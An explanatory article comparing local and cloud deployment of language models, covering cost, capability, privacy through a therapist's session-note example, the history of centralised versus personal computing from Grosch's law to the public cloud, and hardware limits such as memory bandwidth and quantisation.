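# Local and cloud AI: cost, capability, privacy and the concentration of providers

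## What it means to run AI locally or in the cloud

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Local AI means running a model on hardware that the user or the user's organisation controls, such as a laptop, a phone or a hospital's own servers. Cloud AI means running it in a data centre that a model provider or a cloud company operates, which is how chatbots usually work. The choice affects the cost and quality of the answers and who can see the questions.

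### Training, weights and tokens

Developers train a model by passing an enormous amount of text through a neural network (many layers of simple arithmetic) and adjusting the numbers inside it until it predicts text well. Those numbers are called weights. Young (2026), in *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?*, calls them "the encoded knowledge the model learned during training". For practical purposes the weights are the model, and anyone who has the file containing them can run it. Running a trained model to get an answer is called inference.

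*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, treats the distinction between training and inference costs as basic. Training is a fixed cost, and the resulting weights can be used to run any number of copies of the model, while inference costs something for every question. Local AI is possible because a household that has the weights doesn't need to train the model itself, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model.

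Models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the software first runs the whole prompt (the user's text) through the network, then produces the answer one token at a time, feeding each new token back in to get the next. Every step uses the weights, so the machine has to keep them where it can read them quickly. The paper's example is a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, while the data-centre chips it mentions hold 80. To run models on smaller machines, developers train smaller ones or store each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantisation.

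Cloud providers charge by the token. OpenAI's flagship models cost between $4.50 and $30 per million output tokens in April 2026, according to *Less Is More* (2026), a paper on building a small model into a phone app. *HARISSA* (2026), a September paper on local models, gives $50 as the price of a frontier model. Even at that price, a 500-token summary costs 2.5 cents, plus a charge for the input text.

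### Open-weight, closed and frontier models

A person can run a model at home only if its developer has released the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a closed model as one where the user enters text, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes out. As part of that procedure, most providers put their own instructions (a system prompt) before the user's message, and many filter the model's output.

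The developer of an open-weight model publishes its complete weights, along with the design details and code needed to run them. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download the model and use it. "Open source" is a stricter label because, as Young notes, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition, also wants developers to release the training data. James Landay of Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) says that "Open weights answer 'Can I run this?'", which is the question that matters when deciding where to run a model.

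A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, so the models that qualify change every few months. Most of them are closed, and anyone who wants the best usually has to use it through a service run by the developer or one of its partners.

### One note, five places

Suppose a therapist in the United States has just typed two pages of notes on a session. They contain the patient's name, a diagnosis and some things the patient has told nobody else. The therapist wants a half-page summary for the file. A language model can easily write one, and the model could run in any of five places.

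The model could run on the therapist's own laptop. The therapist installs a program such as Ollama, which runs open-weight models on personal computers, and downloads a model once. The program loads the weights into the laptop's memory, turns the note into tokens and writes the summary. After the download, the laptop could stay offline. Developers keep releasing suitable models. *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer* (Dent, 2026) describes one released in August 2026. Phones can also do some of this, with much smaller models.

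If the therapist works for a hospital, the note might go to a machine in the hospital's own server room without leaving the internal network. Organisations call this running a model on-premises. Physicists at CMS, one of the large particle detectors at CERN, work this way with an assistant for the people who run the experiment's computing. In *Archi* (2026), they compared Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, running on their own processors, with OpenAI's closed models. A human panel scored the best Qwen set-up 0.36 points below GPT-5.5, but it matched GPT-5.3, which was then about four months old.

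A clinic without the money or staff for such machines can rent one from a cloud company and load an open-weight model onto it. The note then leaves the building, but the clinic still chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides whether to keep any record of the request. Renting also lets the clinic run larger models, up to a point. Metavert's *Open-Weight Models* reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, which would fill 3.2 terabytes of memory at two bytes each. Few organisations can host a model that size, so most people who use the largest open-weight models use them through someone else's service.

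A sealed cloud service relies on confidential computing, which runs the model in a hardware-protected area that is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator. Before sending the note, the therapist's software requests an attestation from the distant machine, a signed proof from the hardware of which software it is running. If the proof is valid, the laptop encrypts the note and sends it, and only the protected area can decrypt it. Apple's private cloud, which handles requests too heavy for its phones and computers, has a similar aim.

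The last and usual way is to paste the note into a chatbot or use an application that calls a provider's model over the internet. The provider's servers receive the note, add the provider's instructions, run the model and send back a summary. During this process, the provider is technically able to read the note. Whether anyone there reads it, and whether the provider keeps a copy, depends on the provider's policy, the contract and the law.

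| Where the model runs | Where the computation happens | Who decides what the software does | Who can read the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| The therapist's laptop | On the laptop | The therapist, by choosing the program and the model | The therapist, and anyone who gets into the laptop |
| The hospital's own servers | In the hospital | The hospital's IT staff | The therapist and the hospital's administrators |
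| A rented server with an open-weight model | In a cloud company's data centre | The clinic | The clinic; the cloud company may have the technical means, whatever its contract allows |
| A sealed cloud service | In the operator's data centre | The operator, though the therapist's software can check what is running | By design, only the therapist |
| A provider's ordinary service | In the provider's or a partner's data centre | The provider | The therapist and the provider, within the limits of contract and law |

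### Where, who controls, who sees

The answer in one of the three right-hand columns does not determine the answers in the other two. Equating local with private and cloud with exposed is often roughly right, but the exceptions are common enough to mislead a careful person.

Ollama can run AI models on the user's own computer or in the cloud. In September 2025 the company added models too large for a personal computer, which run in data centres (*Cloud models*, 2025). The user types the same command for both, and the visible difference is the word "cloud" at the end of the model's name. The blogger datawookie writes in *Ollama Cloud* (2026) that "the command still looks local." Under Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the company has no access to prompts that run on the user's machine. It processes prompts sent to cloud models for as long as the request takes, may use outside companies to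 help with inference, and promises not to train on any of this data. A therapist who installed Ollama to keep notes on a laptop would send a note to outside servers if they used a cloud model to process it. Users can switch off the cloud features.

Other programs split a single conversation between the user's machine and the cloud. Raycast, which makes a desktop assistant, sends chats with a local model directly to the Ollama software on the user's machine, so the text never reaches Raycast. A few tools, including image generation, still run on Raycast's servers.

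Users can also have control over a model without running it on their own hardware. Michaelov and colleagues point out that a user who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run a known, fixed version of a model. This is as true on a rented server as on the user's own machine. Users of closed models have no such assurance. Michaelov and colleagues note that the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023, although the models' names stayed the same. Providers also retire old versions, including both GPT-3.5 versions in that comparison. A clinic that has tested its summaries carefully might therefore have more control with an open-weight model in someone else's data centre than with a closed one.

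Owning the device may give a user little say over where AI requests are processed. Apple's system automatically determines whether a request runs on the device or goes to Apple's cloud, a decision known as routing. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, expects this to matter commercially: "The company that controls the interface may control the routing decision."

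Companies other than the model's host may also see a user's data. *Where should the AI actually run?* (Hoeijmakers, 2026) describes a filter that strips names and addresses from a message before it reaches the model. The filter usually runs on the application maker's server, so the application maker still receives the personal details. Running it in the user's browser removes them before the message is sent. A therapist buying a note-taking product faces the same issue, because the company selling it may see every note wherever the model runs.

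Under the privacy law HIPAA, the US health department (HHS) requires a health-care provider to sign a special contract with any cloud company that stores or processes patient records for it, even if the company holds only encrypted records and has no key. HHS says such companies generally don't qualify for the exemption given to mere carriers such as the postal service. By that reasoning, the therapist would need a contract for the rented server, the ordinary chatbot and the sealed service, even though the sealed service's operator is not supposed to be able to read the data.

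### The trade-off

*Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic conflict. The cloud has abundant computing power but exposes the user's prompts to a remote service, while running everything on the device is often infeasible on consumer hardware. The arguments for the cloud are stronger models and shared costs, since one expensive machine can answer many customers at once. The main argument for running models locally is control over data. Local models also keep working without a connection, which matters where connections are poor. In 2024, 83% of city dwellers used the internet, compared with 48% of rural people, according to UNDP's *Why the future of AI is also local* (2026).

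Advocates of both local and cloud AI tend to overstate their case. *Less Is More* describes the privacy of on-device inference as "an architectural fact", whereas a cloud company can only promise privacy. That holds if the application sends nothing out, but users have to check, since Ollama, for example, also offers cloud models. The same paper puts the cost of an on-device query at exactly zero. Mitchell seems closer to the truth in saying that running AI locally moves the cost into hardware, memory, energy and upkeep. Mitchell also notes that Intel, one of the most vocal advocates of local AI, makes chips for PCs, which is a reason to check its claims but doesn't prove them wrong.

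*OpenJarvis* (2026) ran the same eight benchmarks on local and cloud models. Qwen3.5-122B, running locally, averaged 80.3%, and the closed Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 83.5%. The local model cost about 800 times less per query, but that leaves out the price of the machine, and a model with 122 billion weights is far too large for an ordinary laptop. The three-point gap could matter too. *HARISSA* notes that a strictly local set-up has no stronger model to pass a hard question to, though it can spend longer on the question or hand it back to the person. That is probably fine for a summary of a therapy session, because the therapist was in the room and can spot a mistake, but it would be more worrying for a diagnosis.

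In late 2026, the quality gap between local and cloud AI is narrow only for those who can run the largest open-weight models. The research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. Both figures include models too large to run outside a data centre. Hardware makers and Apple have settled on a mixture, handling routine or private work near the user and sending the hardest requests to the cloud. The therapist's summary is both routine and private, so it is well suited to the laptop.

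## How computing has moved between central machines and users' own, 1960s to 2010s

Long before language models, people argued over whether to run work on a large shared machine or on their own. Since the 1960s, computing has moved out to users' own machines and back to central ones several times, for a different reason each time.

### Why the big machines came first

In 1953 Herbert Grosch, an astronomer who had moved into computing, compared the cost of arithmetic on machines of different sizes. A multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator. A big computer did a million of them in an hour for $400, or 0.04 cents each. Shape of Code's *early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) quotes the general rule Grosch proposed, that economy grows only as the square root of speed. Under this rule, a machine has to be a hundred times as fast to calculate ten times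 as cheaply.

As usually stated, Grosch's law is that a computer's power rises with the square of its price. Bigger machines therefore do each calculation for less. Twice the money buys four times the power, so each calculation costs half as much.

Suppose ten departments have $100,000 each, and a machine at that price has one unit of power. Separate machines would give them ten units in total, but a shared $1 million machine would have a hundred, or ten times as much for each department. If ten units were enough, they could instead share a machine costing about $316,000 and keep the rest of the money.

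Grosch's law initially rested on little evidence. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, Grosch recalled plotting a few points on scrap paper in 1949 or 1950, with log tables and desk calculators at one end and the first electronic computers at the other. Shape of Code reports that the curve Kenneth Knight later fitted to computers from 1953 to 1961 nevertheless comes close to Grosch's. Until the late 1970s, writers on the subject agreed almost unanimously that centralising computers saved money, according to *Centralized vs. decentralized computing* (King, 1984), a survey of the debate inside organisations.

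### Time-sharing and the computer utility

Pooling money for one computer helps ten departments only if they can all use it. In the 1950s they had to queue. A programmer handed over a deck of punched cards, the operators ran the jobs one after another, and the results came back hours later. Time-sharing removed the queue by having the computer work on each person's job for a fraction of a second before moving to the next. It returned to each job so quickly that every user, sitting at a terminal, seemed to have the machine to themselves.

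MIT built one of the first large time-sharing systems. Robert Fano, who ran the project, described it in *The Computer Utility and the Community* (1967). The university had two installations, and each could serve about 30 people at once and usually answer a small request within a few seconds. Users shared a disk that held about 36 million words. Their private programs and data filled most of it, and the system automatically copied every new file.

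In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that companies might one day sell computing the way they sold electricity or telephone service. This "computer utility" is recognisably the idea behind cloud computing, but it took about 45 years to arrive on a large scale, partly because of the cost of communications. Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation whose ideas helped shape the internet, explained in *The Coming Computer Utility* (1967) that computing was getting cheaper so fast that the main limit on sharing a machine was now the cost of connecting users to it. US rules made this worse by letting users pool their traffic on an expensive line only if they all belonged to one company, which favoured big companies. Baran's *Communication Policy Issues for the Coming Computer Utility* (1968) put communications at more than half the cost of some planned systems.

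Baran's point also applies to every later shift between central machines and users' own. Grosch's law compares the cost of computing on large and small machines but leaves out the cost of the line between the user and the machine. A central machine can therefore compute more cheaply and still cost more to use once the line is included.

### The privacy objection

Sharing a computer meant leaving one's files on it. In a March 1967 talk, published as *Remarks on the Question of Privacy*, Baran warned mental health professionals that shared systems would at first lack safeguards to match the sensitivity of what they stored. A therapist deciding whether to paste a session note into a chatbot has much the same worry.

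By then the US Congress was holding hearings on a much larger collection of files. In 1965 a committee of social scientists, led by the Yale economist Richard Ruggles, had proposed a National Data Center to hold the government's statistical records. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) reports that twenty agencies had more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 tapes, and that researchers often couldn't find out what existed. Edgar Dunn, whom the government's budget office hired to study the plan, thought that gathering the tapes would achieve little unless researchers could also match records from different agencies.

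This was the main point of dispute, because matching records is also how one compiles a dossier on a person. Supporters of the centre said that they wanted only statistics. At a House hearing in July 1966, Representative Frank Horton asked Baran whether Congress could require a computer that produced only statistics. Baran replied that this would perhaps be possible if one knew in advance every question one would ever want to ask. Otherwise, he said, the centre would have to keep the raw records. When Horton suggested that the technology to protect individuals was not yet good enough, Baran agreed. The blog post *The Computer and Invasion of Privacy (1966)* (2020) reproduces part of the testimony, including Baran's reply about statistics.

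He did recommend precautions. He wanted operators to encrypt the lines that carried embarrassing data and never to store files in readable form. He wanted outside auditors to make surprise checks of the programs for a "secret door" left by a programmer. The system should record who asked for what, and alert a person when one file received an unusual number of requests. Sixty years later, this is still a fair list of what a careful cloud company does, but customers still have to trust the company because it carries out most of these precautions itself.

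Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings, worried less about the planners' motives than about what the centre might become "as the years roll by". Newspapers invoked Big Brother, and in August 1968 Gallagher's subcommittee recommended postponing the project until there was a way to protect privacy. It never went ahead. The media scholar Jennifer Holt, in *60 Years Ago, Congress Warned Us About the Surveillance State. What Happened?*, thinks the victory backfired because legislators concentrated on the government and left private companies alone, and those companies became the main holders of Americans' personal data.

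Holt is right about where the data ended up, but stopping the centre probably did not cause this. Credit bureaus and hospitals were already building computer files in the 1960s, and would surely have continued if the government had built its data centre. Keeping the records scattered may not have given the public much privacy either. A Senate survey in 1966 found more than three billion records on individuals in federal agencies, some of them covered by confidentiality rules that nobody enforced.

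### Minicomputers, microprocessors and the end of Grosch's law

Minicomputers, which were the size of a cabinet rather than a room, began to change the argument over central computing in the mid-1970s. They were less powerful than mainframes, the big central computers, but cost far less and could handle many of the small jobs that departments had been sending to the centre. According to King, a mainframe needed approval from top management, but a department could buy a minicomputer in pieces, each cheap enough for a more junior manager to approve, and have a working system before anyone at the top asked about it.

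Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, cut the price of computers again. By 1980 a small computer with a hard disk, a terminal and a printer cost less than $6,000. IBM launched its Personal Computer in 1981, and by the late 1980s PCs were common in offices.

By then Grosch's law no longer described the market. *Economies of scale in computing*, published in 1987, compared prices and performance and found constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the money bought about twice the power. Within one class of similar machines, a more expensive model might still give more power for the money. But a company could no longer assume that a mainframe computed more cheaply than a group of small machines.

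The usual explanation is mass production. A chip factory is expensive to build, but each additional chip costs little to make, so a processor that sells in the millions becomes very cheap for its power. Economies of scale had shifted from the size of the computer to the number of identical computers sold. In the earlier example, the ten departments lose nothing by buying ten small machines if sales to ten million other customers have lowered the price of each.

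Cheap hardware didn't make computing cheap. King cites an estimate that in 1955 organisations spent seven times as much on hardware as on software, and that by 1985 they would spend nine times as much on software as on hardware. He also describes a university's financial administrators who were unhappy with the campus computer centre and bought their own minicomputer, with a staff of ten to run it. Three years later they had two minicomputers, a third on the way and a staff of 40, and the computer centre had grown as well.

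### What the argument was about

King's survey distinguishes three things that people had been calling "centralised". Control is about who makes the decisions, location is about where the machines and people are, and function is about where a task sits in the organisation, for instance whether each division keeps its own accounts or sends everything to one accounting office. An organisation can centralise one and decentralise another. A company might put computers in forty branch offices and still have head office choose every program that runs on them.

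King thought the main issue in choosing between central and departmental computing was control over who did the computing and what they did with it. The question, in his words, was usually "who's way is it going to be?" Most of the published debate instead treated the choice as a trade-off between efficiency, which favoured the centre, and better service to users, which favoured the departments. In King's history of office computing, the finance department in many companies got the first computer because payroll and accounts were easy to automate. Other departments then had to ask finance for time on it, and finance put its own work first. Companies responded by setting up separate data-processing departments under top management, which left every department, including finance, waiting as a customer. When small computers arrived, managers who had resented this for years and already wanted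 their own machines could at last justify them as affordable.

This is persuasive, though King's evidence is mostly organisational studies and cases he had observed, and motives are difficult to measure. Cost also mattered, since departments already wanted their own computers in 1965 and most didn't get one until the price fell.

### Client and server

Companies had put PCs on every desk, but their records were still on the mainframe. In the late 1980s, the industry settled on client-server computing as the solution. The PC, or client, handled the screen and simple analysis. When the user finished an entry, the PC sent it to a more powerful machine, the server, which updated the shared records. The trade press expected client-server computing to replace the mainframe quickly.

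*Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (Bresnahan and Greenstein, 1996) used annual surveys to follow 12,545 American sites that had mainframes in 1989, mostly the data centres of large organisations. By the end of 1994, 7,515 of them had bought their first client-server equipment, on a broad definition that counted any minicomputer or workstation (a powerful desktop machine) under the computing department's control. A narrower definition, which required signs that the machine was working as a server, gives 5,316. Only 1,857 sites, about 15%, had got rid of their last mainframe. The true figures could be somewhat higher, because 2,549 sites left the survey during the period.

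At the sites that remained, the most common arrangement in 1994 was a mix of mainframes and servers. Total mainframe capacity was still growing, but more slowly. Companies left old programs on the mainframe and put new ones on servers, which saved them from buying a bigger mainframe. Some took the safe but very expensive approach of running the old and new systems side by side for months until they trusted the new one.

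Bresnahan and Greenstein attributed the delay to what they call co-invention, the work that users have to do to make a technology useful, such as rewriting programs, changing people's jobs and reorganising the office. The sites with the most complicated systems had the most of this work to do and were the slowest to finish. Bresnahan and Greenstein also tested and rejected the explanations that IBM and other vendors had locked their customers in and that computing departments had stalled to protect their jobs.

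This only partly contradicts King, who was explaining why people wanted to move computing, while Bresnahan and Greenstein were explaining how long it took them. They judged the power of a computing department partly by how much of its important software it had written itself, which is an indirect measure of office politics. The finding about effort is better supported, and it fits the long period in which most sites ran both kinds of machine.

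### The pendulum

Many writers describe this history as a pendulum. According to *Centralization Momentum*, a 2005 article in *Communications of the ACM*, computing was centralised in the early 1960s, spread out until 1987, moved back towards the centre until 1992, spread out again, and began returning to the centre in the late 1990s.

The swing back to central computing in 1987 was a reaction to problems caused by decentralisation. Departments had bought hardware and software that didn't work together, and the same customer might appear in several databases with different details. Companies were also paying for duplicate data centres and software licences. The article marks the turn with a publication from that year which urged managers to centralise standards, telecommunications and shared services again. By 1992 dissatisfaction with centralisation was growing. Managers thought decentralised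 departments gave better service. The central systems still communicated poorly with one another, and the early web offered a way to bypass them. Companies then started trading online with their suppliers, and online shops spread their servers around the world to respond to customers faster.

Companies returned to central machines in the late 1990s because managers wanted the same up-to-date figures in every office, and because one site is easier to guard and back up than fifty. The price of computers mattered less. The article argues that after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, a central site with several backup copies was also the arrangement most likely to survive a disaster at a reasonable cost. One of its examples is Siemens, which had more than two dozen business units in 190 countries and wanted customers to be able to order through a single system.

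Thin clients, which also date from this period, are simple terminals that display programs running on a server, much like the earlier time-sharing terminals but with better screens. Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle promoted a version in the mid-1990s as a cheap replacement for the PC. It sold poorly, partly because PCs were becoming cheap too. Thin clients did better inside large companies, where the purchase price had never been the main expense. Companies including Hallmark and Lexmark reported savings of up to half the total cost of ownership after moving programs to central servers and standardising what employees used.

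The dates need some caution. The 2005 article places the return to central computing between 1987 and 1992, yet about 69% of the client-server starts that Bresnahan and Greenstein counted took place from 1989 to 1991. King's distinctions explain the mismatch. Companies were buying smaller machines but often putting them in the central data centre, under the central department, so computing could spread out by machine size while staying central in location and control. The 2005 article also acknowledges that companies could centralise their hardware while the internet encouraged the opposite.

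Sunyaev, Avital and Lacity (2026), in *From ideology to design*, extend the pendulum comparison to cloud platforms and language models. In their account, new technologies often begin with a few organisations that have the expertise and infrastructure, and later worries about dependency and accountability lead people to try to spread control more widely. This describes the history well but is not a reliable forecast, because computing swung back in response to particular prices and annoyances, and nothing guarantees whether or when similar ones will arise.

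### The public cloud, and the features that moved to phones

In 2006 Amazon began renting out virtual servers, which are slices of its own machines that behave like separate computers, for ten cents an hour each. A company that needed a hundred of them for one day a month could pay $240 a month instead of owning a hundred machines that sat idle for the other 29 days or so. Grosch hadn't considered this economy of scale. Amazon's computers were ordinary ones, and the saving came from sharing buildings, staff and spare capacity among customers who were busy at different times. Fast, cheap internet connections had meanwhile removed the obstacle that Baran described.

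The Technology Policy Institute's *Cloud Computing* (2018) points out that a client-server system was available only inside one organisation, whereas anyone with broadband could use the cloud. Estimates of cloud revenue for 2017 ranged from just under $150 billion to about $180 billion.

The cloud centralised the location of computing more than any mainframe had, but it could give users within a company more independence. A marketing team with a company credit card could now rent a server without asking the computing department, much as an earlier generation had bought minicomputers in instalments. The company as a whole, however, came to depend on Amazon or one of its rivals.

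Machine learning first reached most people through remote servers. When Apple introduced the voice assistant Siri in 2011, the phone sent recordings of the user's speech to Apple's servers, because a phone couldn't run a good speech recogniser. Over the next few years phones got chips designed for neural networks, and researchers learned to shrink the models. In 2019 Google put a recogniser into its phone keyboard, Gboard, that ran entirely on the device. The model took up about 80 megabytes, small enough to download like any other app. It avoided the delay of contacting a server and worked without a signal.

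Google had also used Gboard to try federated learning, which it announced in 2017. In federated learning, each phone downloads the current model, trains it a little on what the user has typed, and sends back only the changes to the weights. A server averages the changes from many phones, updates the model and sends it out again. Companies normally collect users' data to train models on their own servers, but here the typed text stays on the phones. The changes can still reveal something about the text, so Google added a method that let the server read only their combined total.

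Federated learning also separates where computing happens from who controls it. The data and much of the computation are on the user's phone, while the company decides which model to train, for what purpose and when to replace it.

### Is local AI the new PC?

In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, an essay for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Ahn (2026) argues that AI is in its mainframe phase. Devices increasingly have chips that can run models, small models are improving, and software can give them the user's own documents. Ahn expects everyday AI to move onto people's devices, as computing did in the 1980s, bringing more privacy and a greater variety of AI systems.

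The comparison has some merit. People bought PCs, though they were less powerful than mainframes, because they were good enough for letters and spreadsheets, were easier to use and didn't belong to the computing department. Similarly, a local model that can summarise a document reliably doesn't need to match a frontier model to be useful.

But the PC spread after big computers had lost their price advantage, and AI data centres still have theirs, because batching lets one expensive machine answer many users in a single pass over the weights. Local AI can be worth having even if it isn't cheaper, but prices may not help it spread as they helped the PC.

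The second difference is what the owner can make with the machine. Someone who bought a PC in 1983 could use it to write programs as well as run them, and could sell what they wrote. Some of the largest software companies began roughly that way. A laptop that can run a model is nowhere near powerful enough to train it, so people who run AI locally depend on weights that someone else trained. Ahn concedes that individuals won't be training large models on their phones.

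Most PC owners never wrote a program. They bought software such as WordPerfect or Lotus 1-2-3 and couldn't change how it worked. Someone with a copy of an open-weight model is better off in some ways. They can train it further on their own examples, which takes far less computing than building a model from scratch, and the developer can't take back a copy already on their disk. But they still depend on some company to keep publishing new models, and that company may stop.

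Ahn gives the example of investment firms that all use the same central model, share its blind spots and make the same bad trades together. Ahn hopes that if each firm adapts its own model, their mistakes will differ. They will differ somewhat, but firms that start from the same published weights and adjust them slightly will probably still make many of the same mistakes, even if they run their copies in separate buildings.

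Market power remained concentrated even as users came to own computers in homes and offices around the world. IBM had dominated large-scale business computing for decades but lost that position as smaller machines took over. Microsoft and Intel then became dominant, with Microsoft supplying the operating system for most PCs and Intel most of their processors. In 1999 a US federal judge found that Microsoft's share of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs had been above 90% every year for a decade.

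## What a personal device can run, and how far it trails the cloud

Whether a personal device is good enough for AI, as the PC was for letters and spreadsheets, depends largely on two numbers on its specification sheet, memory size and memory bandwidth. Bandwidth is the number of gigabytes per second that the processor can read from memory.

### Memory and bandwidth

A model's weights have to fit in memory. The space they need in bytes is the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. A model with 32 billion weights at 4 bits each takes up 16 GB. The software also keeps a running record of the conversation, which grows with the text, and the operating system needs memory too. This model won't fit on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, but it will run on one with 32 GB.

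Memory bandwidth limits how fast a device can generate text. The processor reads the weights once for each token, so its maximum speed in tokens per second is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. Apple's M4 Max chip, sold in expensive laptops and desktops, reads at most 546 GB per second, which allows up to 34 tokens per second with 16 GB of weights. At that speed, a 500-token summary of the therapist's session note would take about 15 seconds, and the words would appear faster than most people read.

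The table below gives the same limit for other machines, calculated from hardware figures in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second with 16 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | The weights don't fit |
| Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000, a workstation graphics card | 24 GB | 672 GB/s | 42 |
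| Apple Mac Studio with M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 34 |
| Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 500 |

Real speeds are lower, but they still differ between devices roughly in proportion to bandwidth. Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, at 4 bits per weight on the iPhone and the M4 Max. The phone averaged 36.8 seconds per question and the Mac 3.5 seconds, so the phone was about ten times slower with about a ninth of the bandwidth. The phone also answered 38% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.5% on the Mac, partly because it used a cruder way of rounding the weights.

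The speed limit has two exceptions. A machine can process many tokens of the user's prompt in one pass over the weights, so the speed of reading a long document depends more on the chip's arithmetic speed. Some software also has a small model draft the next few tokens, which the large model checks in a single pass. If most of the drafted tokens are right, the large model produces text faster than the limit would otherwise allow.

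### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Developers usually release weights at 16 bits each, at which the 32-billion-weight model would take up 64 GB. Quantisation rounds the weights to 8 bits, 4 or fewer. This cuts the memory needed and raises the speed limit by the same factor, but reduces accuracy somewhat.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran eight open-weight models at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points each time they halved the bits. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level exam questions, the 14-billion-weight Qwen3-14B scored 54.5% at 16 bits, 52% at 8 bits and 49% at 4 bits.

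Some researchers advise choosing the largest model that fits at 4 bits over a smaller one at full precision. In their example, Qwen3-14B at 4 bits beat Qwen3-4B at 16 bits by 49% to 48.5%. A difference of half a percentage point on 10,000 questions could easily be chance, and the two models take up nearly the same space (7 GB and 8 GB), so the example suggests that the two choices are about equally good. Compressing the larger model is probably still better on a laptop, since at 4 bits the model uses about a third of the energy.

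Some people store model weights at fewer than 4 bits. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook Pro, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. It compared models on the Intelligence Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis calculates from a set of hard benchmarks. The best score rose from 10 in May 2024, for Llama 3 70B, to 47 in May 2026, for DeepSeek V4 Flash with many of its weights at 2 bits.

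The article's claim that local intelligence doubled every 10.7 months is overstated. An index of test scores has no natural unit, so a model scoring 47 isn't 4.7 times as capable as one scoring 10. Artificial Analysis also usually tests the versions that companies host, so the 2-bit version might score below 47. The improvement is still very large for a machine whose memory didn't grow.

### Models that use part of their weights at a time

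An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory because the next token may need different ones, but the processor reads only the chosen experts, whose weights are called active.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 120 billion weights and uses fewer than 20 billion of them per token. At 4 bits it needs 60 GB of memory. If the M4 Max had to read all 60 GB for each token, it could generate at most 9 tokens a second. It only has to read 10 GB or less, which raises the limit to at least 55 tokens a second.

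Mixture-of-experts models suit Apple's larger machines, which have a lot of memory at a middling speed. Gaming graphics cards have fast memory but little of it, so a dense model of about 30 billion weights is usually a better fit. Osman's talk *The Desktop Frontier* (2026) compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The older has 397 billion weights, of which 17 billion are active, and would need about 200 GB at 4 bits per weight. The newer is dense, with 27 billion weights, and would need less than 14 GB. Osman, whose company makes software for running AI locally, says the small model beats the large one, but according to the published write-up of the talk, the large model still wins several comparisons of knowledge and reasoning.

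The strongest open-weight models are mixtures of experts that no personal device can hold. According to Osman, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion weights and runs on a server with eight professional graphics cards or on a DGX Station, a very powerful workstation that fits under a desk. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits per weight, it would take up 1.4 terabytes, about 11 times the memory of the largest MacBook Pro.

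In *Local AI comes from China and fits on a consumer GPU* (2026), the owner of a gaming laptop with 24 GB of video memory complains that people rarely distinguish "open" from "hostable", and calls an AI that runs only on data-centre hardware "a subscription with extra steps." That is a little unfair, because a clinic that rents a server still controls its model. But it is a fair warning to anyone who reads that open-weight models have nearly caught up and expects to run one at home.

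### How many questions a local model can answer

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues mainly aimed to find out how much of people's everyday AI use could move to their own machines. The title refers to a measure of accuracy relative to power use. They first released the study in November 2025 and have since revised it.

The researchers collected about a million questions, none of which had follow-up messages. Half were real messages people had sent to ChatGPT. Most of the others were reasoning problems, largely in science, mathematics and computing, and the remaining 38,500 were exam questions. The researchers ran more than 20 local models, each with at most 20 billion active weights, on eight kinds of chip, some made for desktop machines and some for data centres.

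The best single local model of 2023 succeeded on 23.2% of the questions, the best of 2024 on 48.7%, and gpt-oss-120b, in 2025, on 71.3%. Closed models also failed a fair number of the questions, so gpt-oss-120b trails them by less than the 28.7 points it falls short of 100%. Averaged over the four sets of questions, it scored 72%, and the best closed model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 80.3%.

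The hardware also changed between the first and last of these results. The 2023 model ran on a card with 24 GB of memory, whereas gpt-oss-120b needs a computer with about 128 GB, which few people own. The smaller gpt-oss-20b, which takes up about 10 GB at 4 bits, averaged 66.7%, so a good ordinary laptop can run a model that scores only about five points lower.

The best-known figure is that local models can answer 88.7% of the questions. A question counts as answered if any of the 20-odd local models got it right, which assumes the user always knows which model to ask. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the best of many models raises the score. This is why their local models together beat the closed ones on some tests, since there were only three closed models to choose from.

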